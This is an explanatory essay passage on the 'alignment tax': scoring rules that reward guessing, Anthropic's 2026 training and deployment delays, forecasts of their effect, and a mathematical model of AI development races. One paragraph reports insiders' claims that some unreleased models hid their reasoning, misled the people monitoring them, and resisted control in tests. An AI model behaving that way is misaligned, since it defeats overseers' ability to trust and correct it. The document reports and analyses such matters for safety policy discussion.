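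A cautious model can also score poorly. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, which is worse than the zero a model would get by never answering. The larger gpt-5-thinking declined only 5% of the questions and still scored 15, because it knew more of the answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, explains why models learn to guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", declining to answer can never raise the expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A developer that trains its model to admit uncertainty will therefore see it fall in most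 rankings, even if it has become more reliable.

Their remedy is to tell the model how sure it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a model that is right with probability p expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is one point when t is 50%, as in the table, and nine when t is 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of two for 75%, but the formula gives three.) Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate honesty test would have little influence alongside all the tests that reward guessing.

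Scoring only accuracy can also distort measurements of the alignment tax. Qwen's SimpleQA score fell after Sun, Zhang and colleagues safety-trained the model, but the score alone can't show whether the model gave more wrong answers or declined more questions.

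## A developer that delays its own models

A developer can also restrict itself by waiting before it trains, uses or releases its next model. The alignment tax is then the delay, and the developer risks falling behind on what Kokotajlo calls "date". Anthropic announced three such delays on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposes laws to slow the whole industry.

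### Three delays at Anthropic

The longest delay is to pretraining, where Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November to January, at least six weeks later. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

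Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The third delay is internal. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work during that time. This wait is a small first step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

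The delay blurs Christiano's distinction between paying the tax and reducing it, because Anthropic is using the time to reduce it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens who had already moved. It has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models' parameters harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

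Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that same month. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The company's October share filing had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

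It is also hard to tell how much the delay harmed Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. An earlier case is slightly more informative. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

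### Why six weeks may amount to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the pretraining delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

The main reason is that Anthropic continued its research. In a model like this, AI systems help to develop better AI systems, so delaying one slows progress only by the extra help it would have given. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to study waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that research continues with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one.

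Some made-up numbers show how the days disappear. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late then costs

$$42 \times 0.06 \approx 2.5 \text{ days of research}$$

Researchers also keep finding better algorithms during those 42 days, and the January training run can use them. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this build-up an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to delay training.

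The result depends heavily on how much the delayed model would have helped. If it made research 50% faster, the same six-week delay would set research back 21 days. If the next model were the first dangerous one, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by most of the six weeks. The estimate of two to three days therefore applies to more distant capabilities, and Anthropic still gets six more weeks to prepare for the model it is about to train.

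A short wait for every new model has a larger effect than one long delay to a single run, because the delays add up. Each generation starts work late, and the models it helps build arrive even later.

| Wait before using each new model for research | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automatable | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
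| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock. The others come from Lifland, who calls the uncertainty high. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Developers who applied it only to major releases would lose less time.

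### How much time alignment might need

Yudkowsky argued that alignment adds development time and roughly estimated how much. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computers, one that hurries where it can but takes enough care to have a reasonable chance of success, and one that cuts every corner. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, it would need at least three years if the careless project needed two, and at least eight if the careless project needed six.

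No American developer has a lead that big. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Yudkowsky is right, a company that alone took the time to finish its alignment work would be overtaken. Lifland is even more pessimistic and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, but Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

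Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think that safety has already fallen behind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to a summary of that report in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found it difficult or impossible to keep the systems under control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders thought the problem fixable while others wanted training to stop, and that they were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

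If a model is never safe enough to release, the tax is everything the company would have earned by selling it. The company could still use the model for its own research, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had already halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

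### A model of the race

Whether a developer can afford to wait depends on its rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Team i has an ability c_i, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s_i between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

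$$c_i - s_i$$

wins, so care slows a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s_i. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level s and wins, the second team expects s(1 − e). To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and it then expects almost that much. It will try this if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), so the most care the leader can afford is

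$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the teams are complete enemies, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With e = 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe, because the second team would rather lose to a careful leader than take risks to win.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. If n teams know nobody's ability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller, where μ is the importance of ability relative to recklessness and e is the enmity between teams. For two complete enemies with μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know all the abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages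 one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Extra teams also add danger, and with five enemies who know nobody's ability, the chance of disaster is 80%. The danger falls if ability matters more than recklessness. With μ = 2, two enemies who know nobody's ability would both choose complete safety.

### Anthropic's margin

Anthropic's choice fits the model, in which a leader gives up part of its lead for safety. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. But its rivals may not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support when Amodei (2026) first called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.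 Expressing support required much less of them than delaying their own models would.

A delay may lose American developers less ground to Chinese ones than the model implies, because the model assumes that no team's ability depends on another's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that much of Chinese companies' speed comes from following American ones, for example by training on the answers of American models. Chinese companies are about seven months behind on public releases. By one estimate, the American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and copying closes about half of that gap. If American companies hold back their newest models, Chinese companies have less to copy, so the gap might not shrink much. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate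 it.

The formula also seems to imply that a developer should speed up now to have a margin it can use later. The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep that option open for the companies that care most about safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this is no different from the plans of people who openly want to dominate, because both decide that they are the good side and should therefore get there first. Amodei accepts that a company at the front "also accelerates the field". In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley uses rough odds to defend Anthropic's position, arguing that dropping out is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly and only 60% when somebody else does. But every team in the race can believe that its own odds are better.

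### Rules that bind everyone

A shared rule can make even the losing team better off. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 and the second team 0.2. If a law makes both teams completely safe, the leader still wins, because the same amount of care slows both equally, but the leader now expects 1 and the second team 0.5. However, if the second team secretly cut its safety level to just under 0.8, it would win and expect nearly 0.8. The rule therefore works only if somebody can check that teams obey it.

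Amodei's proposed law includes independent evaluators inside each company, who could do some of that checking. Under the race model, they have a reason to be careful about what else they publish. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rival that reads this learns how far behind it might soon be, but not whether Anthropic is keeping to a safety rule.

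OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on how well new models may predict text, to last until developers can better understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but less than other measures, partly because developers could game it. For example, a company could probably build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it score badly at predicting ordinary text.

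A company could also pause first and see whether others follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a pause that ends if it doesn't cause other companies to pause. During the pause, staff would move to alignment and products. This limits how much the company can lose. Irving admits that conditional promises are hard to get from companies, since keeping them means acting on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing.

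### Too little, or harmful

Many of Amodei's critics think the delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude before nobody can stop the process, and no progress during each 14-day wait. The total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days, which is generous because research would continue during the waits. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the negotiations fail. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

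Other critics think the slowdown itself would do harm. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea.

 

Le Pogam objects to the proposed laws because rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow would let the leading developers shut out newcomers. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei's essay doesn't explain who would restrain the officials with the power to switch AI off. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

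A delay also postpones whatever good the models would have done. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan mention new cures and abundant robotic labour, and say that nobody should take a slowdown lightly. They still want the United States to prepare for one now, starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.
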